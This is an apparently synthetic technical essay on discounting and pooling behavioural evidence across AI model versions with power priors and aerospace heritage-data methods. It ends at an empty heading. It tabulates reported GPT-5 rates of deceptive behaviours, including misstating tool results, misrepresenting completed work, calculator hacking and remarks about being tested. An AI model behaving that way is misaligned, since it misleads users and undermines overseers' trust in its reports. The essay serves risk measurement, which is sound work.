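# Discounting and pooling behavioural evidence across AI model versions in quantitative risk estimates

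## The rate being estimated and the two simplest ways to treat older versions

A quantitative risk estimate for an AI model is a numerical estimate of the harm the model is likely to cause over some period of use. Developers replace their models every few months, sometimes every few weeks, so the people assessing a new version usually have a long record of how earlier versions behaved and a short record of the new one. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they ask whether patients from past trials can stand in for new ones. Reliability engineers have it when they certify a redesigned part based on the old part's failure history, which they call heritage data. Much of the method for AI models comes from these two fields.

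### What the estimate needs

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, describe the most direct way to combine the two, which is to multiply the probability of each harmful event by its severity and add up the products. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) splits the same quantity into the failure rate on a benchmark, the real-world prevalence of the relevant situation and the severity of each harm, and notes that current safety benchmarks report only the failure rate.

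For a deployed model, the corresponding quantities are the behaviour rate, which is how often a defined misbehaviour occurs per task or conversation; exposure, which is the number of tasks or conversations in which it could occur; and harm per event, which is the cost of one occurrence. If an agent misbehaves in 2 of every 100,000 tasks, users give it 10 million tasks in a year, and each event costs $500 to put right, the expected harm for the year is 200 events with a total cost of $100,000.

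The unit of the rate matters because, as Gasiola and colleagues observe, the chance of harm in one interaction can be tiny while the chance of some harm during a year is large. At 2 events per 100,000 tasks, any single task will almost certainly pass without incident, but a customer who runs 100,000 tasks has an 86% chance of at least one event. Gasiola and colleagues also discuss how multiplying probability by severity can make an extreme but very unlikely harm look minor, and they read the AI Act as putting severity first for that reason. An assessor who follows them still needs the rate afterwards, and the records of older versions can help estimate it.

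*CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated time horizon, and states that this figure may change with the data, the model or the conditions of deployment. The record of an earlier model version therefore reflects its users and tools as well as the model itself.

### Why a new version has so little record

Before release, a developer has test results and perhaps some data from internal use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 queries will rarely appear in an evaluation set of that size.

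A version's behavioural record grows after release, but not for long. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, measured misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations for four successive versions of GPT-5. The GPT-5 sample spans about three months of 2025. The GPT-5.1 sample covers four weeks and ends on 9 December, two days before the GPT-5.2 sample begins. Each of these versions has a sample of roughly 200,000 conversations, so a behaviour that occurs 5 times per 100,000 would appear about ten times. Every sample begins only once the public is using the model, which is too late to inform the decision to release it.

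The same problem is more severe for self-driving cars. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a fatal crash during testing may force a redesign, which could make the fatality data obsolete.

### From a count to a rate

The examples throughout use one fictional case, in which an AI agent works on users' computers and may delete files without permission. The earlier version, called the predecessor, did this 20 times in 1,000,000 tasks. The new version under assessment, called the successor, has done it once in 50,000 tasks. Both counts use the same definition and detection method, and the tasks are of the same kind, though real records are rarely this comparable. In a variant of the case, neither version has deleted files without permission.

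Each record has the same raw rate, 2 per 100,000, but the records differ in how much evidence they provide about the unknown rate, λ. Bayesian statistics gives a simple way to express this difference. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of λ before the new data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the observed count for each possible value of λ. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior, the distribution over λ given the data.

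If each task carries the same small chance of an event, independently of the others, the number of events in n tasks follows a Poisson distribution with mean nλ. The convenient prior to pair with it is a Gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive numbers with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/b. Leaving out constants, the steps for x events in n tasks are:

- prior: λ^(a − 1) · e^(−bλ)
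- likelihood: λ^x · e^(−nλ)
- posterior: λ^(a + x − 1) · e^(−(b + n)λ), which is Gamma(a + x, b + n)

The prior acts like an earlier observation of *a* events in *b* tasks, and updating adds the *x* events and *n* tasks from the new data to those counts. Any evidence carried over from an older version can enter the same way, as extra events and extra tasks, and the dispute is over how many to add.

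A prior that carries nothing over from older versions needs values of a and b close to zero. The calculations here use Gamma(0.5, 0), which is equivalent to half an event in zero tasks. This is the Jeffreys prior for a Poisson rate, which statisticians use as a default when they want the data to dominate. Its total probability is infinite, so it is not a proper distribution on its own, but combining it with data from a single task gives one. Williams and colleagues use the equivalent prior for proportions when they turn counts into rates, adding half an event to the count and one task to the total. For 1 event in 50,000 tasks, their formula and the Gamma model both give 3.0 per 100,000.

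The posterior mean is the best single estimate for computing expected harm. For a safety decision, the assessor usually also wants a one-sided 95% upper bound, the value below which 95% of the posterior probability lies. Gasiola and colleagues describe using an upper bound as a way to err on the side of caution by deliberately overestimating the risk where data are thin.

### What a clean record shows

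When no events have been observed, the raw rate is zero. Gasiola and colleagues warn against taking that literally, because a developer who may report a probability of zero for anything not yet observed has a reason to collect as little data as possible.

It is better to start from the chance of seeing no events. If the true rate is λ, the probability of no events in n tasks is about e^(−nλ), which falls to 5% when nλ reaches 3.0. Any rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one event with at least 95% probability. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also explains a figure that Zhao and colleagues take from a RAND Corporation study. Human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they are as safe.

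For 50,000 clean tasks the rule gives a bound of 6 per 100,000, so the record excludes only rates above that. An agent that deletes files at the predecessor's rate of 2 per 100,000 would get through 50,000 tasks without a deletion 37% of the time. Rarer failures can be missed in larger samples too. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

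The Bayesian bound for the same clean record is 3.8 per 100,000 with the Gamma(0.5, 0) prior and 6.0 with the flat prior, Gamma(1, 0), although the two priors differ by only half an imaginary event. Zhao and colleagues point out that with few or no failures the conclusion is highly sensitive to the prior, and that assumptions added for mathematical convenience can make it dangerously optimistic. They also caution that 95% means different things in classical and Bayesian statistics. The classical statement is about how probable a clean record would be if the rate were high, while the Bayesian one is about the rate itself, given a prior. With 21 events in 1,050,000 tasks, the choice of default prior hardly matters, as the bound is 2.9 per 100,000 with the flat prior and 2.8 with Gamma(0.5, 0).

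All these bounds assume that tasks are independent. An agent that misreads one company's folder structure may delete files in fifty tasks in a row, and 50,000 tasks from a handful of companies then provide far less information than 50,000 independent tasks would. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, say there are often good reasons to expect software failures to be correlated, and cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the result.

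### Ignoring the predecessor, or counting it in full

The no-pooling approach discards the older record. The successor's posterior is Gamma(1.5, 50,000), with a mean of 3.0 per 100,000. The 95% point of a Gamma distribution with a = 1.5 and b = 1 is 3.91, and dividing by 50,000 gives an upper bound of 7.8 per 100,000.

Full pooling treats the two versions as one system and adds their records, giving 21 events in 1,050,000 tasks. The posterior is Gamma(21.5, 1,050,000), with a mean of 2.05 per 100,000. Its 95th percentile is 29.65 / 1,050,000, so the upper bound is 2.8 per 100,000.

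| Treatment | Events | Tasks | Mean per 100,000 | Upper bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 1 | 50,000 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| Full pooling | 21 | 1,050,000 | 2.05 | 2.8 |
| No pooling, clean variant | 0 | 50,000 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Full pooling, clean variant | 0 | 1,050,000 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

In the clean variant the two bounds are 21 times apart, and the successor's own results do nothing to choose between them.

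Clinical statisticians know both extremes from working with historical controls, who are patients given the standard treatment in earlier trials. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* uses an analysis of the current trial alone as its benchmark for no borrowing. *Summarising salient information on historical controls* puts discarding the old data and naive pooling at opposite ends of a range of techniques. According to that paper, discarding is acceptable where the differences between old and new are irreconcilable, and pooling only where both sets of patients come from essentially the same study, which is seldom the case.

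Full pooling assumes that successive versions of a model misbehave at the same rate. Rates do differ between versions, but the assumption does better than one might expect. Williams and colleagues tested it with a naive forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. Their own method, which regenerates replies in old conversations with the new model, beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour but did no better on average, largely because many rates had barely changed. Other rates changed a lot. Misstating the results of tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 18, so full pooling would have badly underestimated the first and overestimated the second.

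### The two errors

The first error is false reassurance. Suppose the successor's true rate has tripled to 6 per 100,000, a change about as large as the one in tool misstatements. An assessor would expect three deletions in 50,000 tasks and would see one or none about 20% of the time. Full pooling would then give a bound of 2.8 per 100,000 or less, under half the true rate. Even if the assessor saw the expected three, the bound would rise only to 3.0, because the million older tasks far outweigh the 50,000 new ones. The successor would have to delete files 31 times in 50,000 tasks, about ten times its true rate, before the bound passed 6.

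After a long run of improvement, a new version can still be worse. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of test data from Waymo's self-driving cars, and they warn that even a model that has forecast well in the past cannot justify high confidence in the latest change to the system. That change could sharply raise the failure rate, and the forecast would not reflect the increase until the next failure.

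If the agent's behaviour has not changed, ignoring the predecessor's data wastes good evidence. The assessor reports a bound nearly four times the true rate, and would need about a million further tasks to bring it down to 2.8. Meanwhile, users may be kept on an older version that is no safer. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* describes a similar trade-off in trials, where borrowing old data can bring more precision and smaller studies if the old and new data agree, but biased estimates, more false positives and less power to detect real effects if they conflict. Pooling can also overstate the risk of a successor that has improved, because the estimate still counts its predecessor's failures.

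### The choices in between

Few assessors will be content with either extreme. *Using historical data to facilitate clinical prevention trials in Alzheimer disease?* lists several compromises that trial statisticians use, including pooling old and new data only after a test finds no difference between them, and giving the old data less weight the more they disagree with the new.

For AI versions, the simplest compromise is to multiply the predecessor's events and tasks by a fixed discount weight between 0 and 1. The weight needs a justification, most naturally from the measured change in behaviour rates between versions. With records from several versions, an assessor can fit a model that estimates all the rates together and pulls each towards the others. The successor's own results can also set the weight, so that the old record counts for less when the two disagree, although one event in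 50,000 tasks is little evidence for setting it this way. Running both versions on the same tasks gives a direct comparison but requires new testing. If the change is hard to model, the assessor can instead use a worst-case bound that relies only on a stated confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. All of these options raise the question of whether any weight above zero is defensible when nobody knows how much the model has changed. Whichever option the assessor chooses, the published estimate has to let a reviewer see how much of it comes from the older versions. Developers' current reports can be judged by the same standard.

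## Fixed discounts on an older version's data

Statisticians apply a fixed discount weight through the power prior, a method that Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen put into general form. In *The Power Prior*, they and their colleagues review its use in fields from clinical trials to economics, and call it arguably the most widely used informative prior where historical data exist. An informative prior brings real evidence into the analysis, unlike Gamma(0.5, 0), which adds almost none.

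### How the power prior works

The power prior updates the initial prior with the old data in the usual way, but first raises their likelihood to a power, a0, which is the discount weight:

power prior ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a0 × initial prior

For the file-deleting agent, whose predecessor has 20 events in 1,000,000 tasks, the steps are:

- likelihood of the old data: λ^20 · e^(−1,000,000λ)
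- the same, raised to a0: λ^(20·a0) · e^(−1,000,000·a0·λ)
- power prior, starting from Gamma(0.5, 0): Gamma(0.5 + 20·a0, 1,000,000·a0)
- posterior, after the successor's 1 event in 50,000 tasks: Gamma(1.5 + 20·a0, 50,000 + 1,000,000·a0)

The assessor multiplies the old version's event and task counts by a0 and adds the results to the successor's own counts. The discounted number of old tasks is the old data's effective sample size, meaning the number of tasks run directly on the successor that would carry the same weight.

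At a0 = 0.1, the old record counts as 2 events in 100,000 tasks. The posterior is Gamma(3.5, 150,000), with a mean of 2.3 and a 95% upper bound of 4.7 per 100,000 tasks. The table shows the same calculation for other weights, with the bound for the clean variant in the last column.

| a0 | Old events counted | Old tasks counted | Mean per 100,000 | Upper bound per 100,000 | Upper bound, clean variant |
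|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 50,000 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 100,000 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 500,000 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 2.05 | 2.8 | 0.18 |

Most of the reduction in the upper bound comes from small weights, because the old record is 20 times the size of the new one. Raising a0 from 0 to 0.1 lowers the bound by 3.1, while raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowers it by only another 1.9. In the clean variant, the bound is 21 times higher at a0 = 0 than at a0 = 1, and only the weight determines where it falls between them. At a0 = 0.1 it is 1.3.

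Ibrahim and colleagues give a formal reason for discounting in this way. They show that the power-prior posterior is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences from the no-pooling posterior, with weight 1 − a0, and the full-pooling posterior, with weight a0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With Gamma distributions, the solution's parameters are the weighted averages of the two posteriors' parameters, which here are 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 21.5 = 3.5 events and 0.9 × 50,000 + 0.1 × 1,050,000 = 150,000 tasks.

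The result holds for every value of a0, so it does not help in choosing one. It also measures distance only from the two extremes, no pooling and full pooling. If the successor deletes files three times as often as its predecessor, full pooling gives the wrong answer, and the best compromise between that answer and the imprecise one from no pooling still contains part of the error.

A second result in the review has the same limit. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that intervals built with a weight a0 strictly between 0 and 1 contain the true value more often than their stated probability, and most often at a0 = 0.5. The result holds for normal linear regression, and approximately for a wider family of models when samples are large. But the proof assumes that old and new data share the same parameters, so it shows that discounting is cautious when the AI model has not changed, which is when an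 assessor least needs caution.

A fixed discount is much less cautious if the successor's rate has tripled to 6 per 100,000. With a0 = 0.1, the upper bound is 5.6 per 100,000 if the successor shows two deletions in its 50,000 tasks and 6.6 if it shows three. A successor with that rate will show two or fewer 42% of the time, so the bound would fall below the true rate in 42% of cases instead of the intended 5%.

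### Widening the estimate and moving it

The tripled rate causes trouble because of something the discount leaves alone. Before the successor's data come in, and setting aside the half event in the initial prior, the power prior has a mean of 20·a0 events divided by 1,000,000·a0 tasks. The weight cancels, and the mean is 2 per 100,000 whatever a0 is. Only the spread changes: the standard deviation grows in proportion to 1/√a0, so at a0 = 0.1 it is about 3.2 times as wide as at a0 = 1. (The mean in the table does drift upwards as the weight falls, but that is the half event, which counts for more when there is less other data.)

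A discount therefore suits an assessor who expects no change on average but is unsure how large the change might be. An assessor who thinks the new version is probably worse, perhaps because it works with wider permissions, has to move the estimate as well, because a discount does not express that belief.

An assessor who expects the successor's rate to be k times the predecessor's can multiply the old rate by k before using it. This keeps the old events and divides the old tasks by k, because the successor would have needed only 1/k as many tasks to produce the same events. The posterior becomes Gamma(0.5 + a0·x0 + x, a0·n0/k + n), where x0 and n0 are the old events and tasks, and x and n are the new ones. With k = 3 and a0 = 0.1, the old record becomes 2 events in 33,333 tasks. Compared with using the same discount alone, the mean rises from 2.3 to 4.2 per 100,000 and the upper bound from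 4.7 to 8.4. That bound is higher than the 7.8 from ignoring the predecessor, which a discount alone can never exceed here.

In the clean variant, the old version has no recorded events, so the two adjustments are equivalent. Setting a0 to 0.1 gives the same bound as counting the old record in full and assuming the new version is ten times worse, because both divide the number of old tasks by ten. Assessors can therefore debate the weight as an assumption about how much worse the new version is.

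Ibrahim and colleagues describe a partial borrowing power prior, in which the old data inform only the parameters that the old and new models have in common. For an AI agent, one could estimate separately how often users' tasks give it an opportunity to delete files and how often it takes that opportunity. The first rate depends mostly on the users, so the old data on it may deserve a high weight, but retraining can change the second. Separating the two requires a record of opportunities as well as deletions.

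### Heritage data in reliability engineering

Rocket and reactor engineers have had to discount old records for decades, and some have written down the discounts as numbers. They borrow older data because a new system has little of its own. Its designers have usually derived it from proven systems, however, as Murugesan, Plappillimadam and colleagues (2019) note of launch vehicles.

The Aerospace Corporation's *Objective Reuse of Heritage Products* (2013) reserves the word "heritage", in the ideal case, for an item with the same design, components, materials, processes and manufacturer as its predecessor. A retrained AI model would not meet this definition if training data and training runs count as materials and processes. The standard is looser in practice. *Sample Size Reduction Based on Historical Design Information and Bayesian Statistics* (2013), a vehicle-industry paper, justifies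 borrowing from earlier designs "when the changes are not drastic", which leaves open what counts as drastic.

*Data Applicability of Heritage and New Hardware For Launch Vehicle System Reliability*, by Al Hassan and Novack of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, describes a method that ranks data sources by their quality and by how well they apply to a new vehicle, taking account of differences in operating environment such as vibration, noise and shock. *Pitfalls and Precautions when using Predicted Failure Data for Quantitative Analysis*, a 2016 presentation from the same centre by Hatfield, Hark and Stott, assigns an error factor to each class of source in a similar ranking. The error factor is the ratio of the 95th percentile of the failure rate to its median. Data on the same component from another launch vehicle get an error factor of 3, and data on a similar component get 4. Aerospace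 data from outside launch vehicles get 5 or 6, data from other industries 6 or 7, and rates calculated from a military handbook 8 or 9. Engineering judgement gets 10 if the process is documented and 15 if it is not.

An assessor can translate an error factor into a discount weight. In the file-deletion case, the power prior at a0 = 0.1 has a 95th percentile about 2.5 times its median. To raise that ratio to 3, the error factor for the most generous class in the NASA ranking, the assessor would need to lower a0 to about 0.06.

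A weakness of fixed weights is that the borrowed evidence grows without limit as the old record grows, whereas an error factor fixes the spread however large that record is. If the predecessor had produced 200 events in 10 million tasks, an error factor of 3 would correspond to a weight of about 0.006. An assessor who kept the weight a0 at 0.1 after 100 million old tasks would be adding 10 million tasks to the successor's 50,000, and the successor's own results would hardly affect the estimate. The US Defense Department's testing office, DOT&E, tells its analysts to avoid priors so informative that they "allow virtually no learning" from the new test.

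Error factors also differ from a0 in their effect on estimated harm. Hatfield and colleagues use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, and define the spread about its median. If the median stays fixed, a wider spread raises the mean to 1.25 times the median at an error factor of 3, and to 3.9 times at 15. Expected harm depends on the mean, so poorly applicable data would produce a higher estimate of harm, which the power prior's discount does not do.

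Widened uncertainties can shrink again when an analyst combines them. In *Characterizing Epistemic Uncertainty for Space Launch Designs*, Novack, Rogers and colleagues (2016) added up five component risks, each with an error factor of 10, and found an error factor of only about 3.6 for the total, because the simulation drew the five values independently and high draws cancelled out low ones. An assessor who sums a dozen misbehaviour rates borrowed from one predecessor would get the same false precision from independent draws, because a single change in training can push many of the rates in the same direction. Novack and colleagues suggest, as an interim remedy, adding up the 95th percentiles to get the upper end of the total.

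Automotive engineers use a knowledge factor, usually written ρ. The prior is a mixture that gives probability ρ to the old product's distribution and 1 − ρ to a flat one, in which every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With ρ = 0.5, the flat part retains some influence for a component that fails a few times in a hundred and is tested on a few dozen units, but almost none when failures are rare. Under the flat part, the chance of seeing exactly 1 deletion in 50,000 tasks is 1 in 50,000, because most of its probability is on implausibly high rates. Under the old record's distribution, the chance is about 36%. Even with ρ = 0.1, updating therefore leaves the flat part with about 0.05% of the probability, and the upper bound is 2.8, the same as under full pooling. A sceptical assessor would need to confine the flat part to plausible rates. The mixture does have the merit of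 shifting towards the flat part if the successor's count is far out of line with the old record, a feature it shares with methods that treat the weight as unknown and let the data inform it.

In other fields, the decision whether to use older data is closer to a yes or no. *Applying Bayesian Reliability Demonstration Testing to Downhole Electronics* (Shrivastava and Balasubramanian, 2025) describes the criteria that engineers at Halliburton apply before including older products' results in the prior for a new oil-well module. The technology must be similar or improved, the earlier tests at least as harsh, the test assumptions similar, and the expected ways of failing the same. In the paper's example, four older products had reliabilities between 92.8% and 99.5%. The spread among them sets the width of the prior, and a distribution with their mean and variance is equivalent to about 29 tested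 units. Two of the four fell short of the new product's average target of 96.87%, but their results still helped reduce the number of units the company would need to test. The paper warns against "hopeful thinking" in the prior, particularly where new data are scarce.

Nuclear engineers don't have a formula for this either. Vaddi and Yigitoglu (2026), in *Advanced Reactor Risk-Informed Licensing*, describe earlier work that graded old failure data as having no, partial or full relevance to a new reactor design. The current US standard for these risk assessments requires analysts to confirm that generic estimates are relevant before reusing them across a plant's operating states, but does not specify how. Vaddi and Yigitoglu propose twelve characteristics for judging a data source. An analyst can settle eleven of them from the source alone, such as its age, its purpose and the conditions in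 which the data were collected. The twelfth is whether the data extrapolate to the new system, and a discount weight would mainly depend on that. The list is meant to make the judgement open to review, but it does not produce a number.

### Checks against outcomes

Numbers like an error factor of 3 rest on engineering judgement, though putting them in a table can make them look more tested than they are. Neither Hatfield and colleagues nor Al Hassan and Novack report how often a component's true failure rate later fell inside the range its classification implied. There is some related evidence on how far estimates made before a system has a record fall short of what the record later shows.

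Hatfield and colleagues compared two estimates of the failure risk of the same theoretical circuit. Handbook predictions gave a risk of 1 in 2.1 million, and field data on the same kinds of component gave 1 in 197,000, about 11 times higher. The handbook model had an error factor of about 4 for the whole circuit. That range was not wide enough to make up for the low estimate, and its 95th percentile was still well below the field-data figure.

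Flight records support the same conclusion. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, counted the first and second flights of new or significantly modified US vehicles from developers with at least five previous successful launches. Of these 151 flights, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10, compared with an estimated failure probability of around 1 in 75 for a mature vehicle. The sample is a fair analogue for successive versions of a model because it includes vehicles whose makers had changed only an engine, an upper stage or the arrangement of boosters.

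Cross and Vesely adjust the failure probability itself, using the formula p = (1 − f)·p0 + f·pε. Here p0 is the mature failure probability, pε is the early-flight one, and f runs from 1 for a part with no heritage credit down to 0 for a fully mature part. In their worked example, they credit an upper-stage engine that has a history of success with five flights, which makes f about 0.12. They give the avionics no credit, partly because the software will be unique to the vehicle. These credits cut the estimated failure probability of the first flight from 0.134 to 0.089. The 151 flights are data, but the number of flights credited to each part is a judgement, which Cross and Vesely do not test against later launches.

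*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the actual risk early in a programme with the risk that analysts could have calculated from what they knew at the time. The ratio of actual to calculated risk was about 5 for the Space Shuttle before its 25th flight, 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, 3 for the American Atlas and 1 for Delta. Delta's designers had started from an earlier rocket, Thor, which failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

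Delta is the best case for borrowing an older version's data, since its designers knew which failures they had inherited and fixed them. On the Shuttle, by contrast, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank in order to comply with a directive, and the change unexpectedly raised the estimated risk of losing a crew by about 80% through extra debris strikes. A developer who changes a model's training for an unrelated purpose can also unexpectedly make a failure more common, as when misstated tool results tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

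These ratios compare total risk with known risk, so they are not estimates of k for a new version. But in nearly every programme that Benjamin and colleagues examined, the early estimate was too low. This is a reason to doubt the assumption behind a pure discount that the error averages out to zero.

### Choosing a0 by judgement

An assessor without measurements of how much rates change between versions has to choose a0 some other way. One option is to ask experts to score how similar the two versions are, then convert the score into a weight. For AI models, the experts might compare the base model, training data, available tools and mix of users. Their answers are useful, but the conversion is arbitrary. There is no rule for whether "same base model, new fine-tuning" should mean 0.5 or 0.1, and in the clean variant, choosing 0.1 instead of 0.5 raises the bound from 0.35 to 1.3 per 100,000.

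Asking the experts for the weight directly is no better. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, cite research in experimental psychology showing that people do not give accurate probabilities when simply asked for a number. The causes they list include motivational bias, where the expert has an interest in the answer, and anchoring, where the expert adjusts an earlier figure. Here, a developer whose previous version has a clean record gains from a high weight, and last year's weight is an obvious anchor. Bedford and colleagues also note that clients and manufacturers may use the same data to support opposite sides of a negotiation. Experts normally improve by comparing their forecasts with results, but they cannot do this with a discount weight because no one ever observes it.

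An assessor can avoid relying on a vague notion of similarity by setting a target effective sample size, which is the number of tasks the old record may contribute. Dividing that number by the length of the old record gives a0. A common-sense limit is that the old data should never outweigh the new, which here means at most 50,000 borrowed tasks and a0 = 0.05. That gives a bound of 5.5 per 100,000, or 1.9 in the clean variant. But the limit depends on the size of the new test, not on how much the model changed, so a minor patch and a complete retraining would receive the same weight if the developer tested them equally. The rule also allows the least borrowing when the new record is shortest. When events are rare, even a large number of borrowed tasks can add almost no information, and the 50,000 tasks here contribute only one event. If the true rate has tripled, the bound at a0 = 0.05 still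 falls below it about 20% of the time.

The third option is to report the whole range of results instead of choosing one weight. Ibrahim and colleagues strongly recommend several sensitivity analyses, including a0 = 0 and a0 = 1, and regard even the guide values that they derive from the data as starting points. For the file-deleting agent, the upper bounds range from 2.8 to 7.8 per 100,000, which may be narrow enough for some decisions. In the clean variant they range from 0.18 to 3.8, so a developer whose limit is 1 per 100,000 learns only that the answer depends on the weight. It is more helpful to solve for the weight that just meets the limit, which is 0.14. The developer can then consider whether the old data should count for at least a seventh of their full weight.

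The full range covers every degree of trust in the predecessor's record, from none to complete, but only on the assumption that the successor's expected rate is the same as the predecessor's. With a threefold worsening, the bound was 8.4, above the top of the range. Setting k, like setting a0, requires some knowledge of how much behaviour rates tend to change from one version to the next.

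## Estimating how much behaviour rates change between versions

The change between versions is easiest to measure as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new rate to the old rate. If a rate rises from 2 to 6 per 100,000, this log ratio is 1.10, and if it falls from 6 to 2, the log ratio is −1.10. Tripling and dividing by three therefore count as changes of the same size, whether the behaviour is rare or common. The between-version spread, τ, is the standard deviation of these log ratios.

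The assessor cannot estimate τ from the file-deleting agent's own history, because two versions give only one log change, and that change is mostly noise when the successor has only one event. They have to estimate τ from other behaviours or other models instead, assuming that the rate of file deletion changes about as much as those rates do.

### The GPT-5 series

We can estimate how much behaviour rates change between versions from the production rates that Williams and colleagues published for successive GPT-5 models. These rates cover 20 categories of behaviour in the "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Eleven categories are kinds of content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing tool results, but one covers only remarks in the model's reasoning that it is being tested.

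GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each sampled conversation for every version. Using the same grader helps because some of its errors cancel in a ratio. If it misses half of all cases in both versions, the ratio stays the same. False alarms, however, pull the ratio towards 1. If the grader wrongly flags 10 replies per 100,000 in both versions, a true rise from 2 to 6 per 100,000 is measured as a rise from 12 to 16, a factor of 1.3 instead of 3. Graded data may therefore understate how much the rates of rare behaviours change between versions.

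The GPT-5.4 sample has about 700,000 conversations, over three times the stated size of the earlier samples. There was no GPT-5.3 Thinking (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026), so the move from 5.2 to 5.4 counts as one step.

### The calculation for GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues publish the rates but no spread, so what follows is fresh arithmetic on their rounded figures:

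- For each category, divide the GPT-5.4 rate by the GPT-5.2 rate and take the natural logarithm.
- Square the 20 log changes and average them, which gives 0.578. The square root is 0.76.
- Estimate how much of this is chance. The variance of the logarithm of a count of x events is about 1/x, so each category contributes 1/(old events) + 1/(new events). The average is 0.073.
- Subtract the chance variance from 0.578, leaving 0.505. The square root is 0.71.

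For example, misstated tool results occurred about 130 times in the GPT-5.2 sample and 1,450 times in the GPT-5.4 sample, so the chance variance is 1/130 + 1/1,450, or less than 0.01.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 | Log change | Chance variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.9 | 4.6 | +1.63 | 0.59 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 | +1.16 | 0.05 |
| Misstating tool results | 65.0 | 206.8 | +1.16 | 0.01 |
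| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 32.1 | +0.94 | 0.04 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 39.0 | +0.78 | 0.03 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 12.3 | +0.54 | 0.08 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 5.2 | +0.40 | 0.17 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 | +0.22 | 0.01 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 322.3 | +0.19 | 0.00 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 13.7 | +0.18 | 0.05 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 | +0.12 | 0.01 |
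| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 259.1 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 246.8 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 11.4 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 3.7 | −0.32 | 0.14 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 34.5 | −0.35 | 0.01 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | −0.45 | 0.03 |
| Claiming background work | 16.0 | 8.3 | −0.66 | 0.05 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 17.6 | −0.94 | 0.02 |
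| Mentioning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.2 | −1.54 | 0.11 |

A spread of 0.71 corresponds to a factor of about 2, since e^0.71 is 2.03. Thirteen of the 20 rates stayed within a factor of 2 in either direction, close to the two-thirds that a bell curve predicts. Williams and colleagues count 11 that changed by at least 1.5 times. (The rounded rates give ten, and reinforcing delusions, at 1.49, is presumably the eleventh.)

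The file-deleting agent's predecessor had a rate of 2 per 100,000. With this spread, the successor's rate has a 95% probability of being between 0.5 and 8 per 100,000 before any data on the successor are available, and about a 6% chance of being at least triple its predecessor's. The equivalent NASA error factor is 3.2, close to the 3 that Hatfield and colleagues assigned to data on the same component from another launch vehicle.

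The average log change is +0.15, a rise of about 16%, but its standard error is 0.17, so there is no clear reason to shift the estimate up or down. The multiplier k from the previous section could reasonably stay at 1 for an ordinary new version.

The extremism figure is the least reliable, because 0.9 per 100,000 is about two events in 200,000 conversations. Leaving that category out lowers the spread from 0.71 to 0.65. The GPT-5.2 sample may also be larger than 200,000. In a sample of that size, the half-event smoothing that Williams and colleagues apply would raise each older rate by 0.25 per 100,000, yet the rate for sexual content is 88.7 both before and after smoothing. For smoothing to leave that rate unchanged to one decimal place, the sample would need at least 500,000 graded replies, and with 500,000 the corrected spread is 0.74. A data-entry error can change the spread by about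 as much. Williams and colleagues at first registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which would have raised the uncorrected spread from 0.76 to 0.83.

Twenty categories give only a rough estimate of τ. If the log changes were independent draws from a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the uncorrected spread would run from 0.58 to 1.10. One training change can move several categories together, so the real uncertainty is larger.

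### Earlier steps in the series

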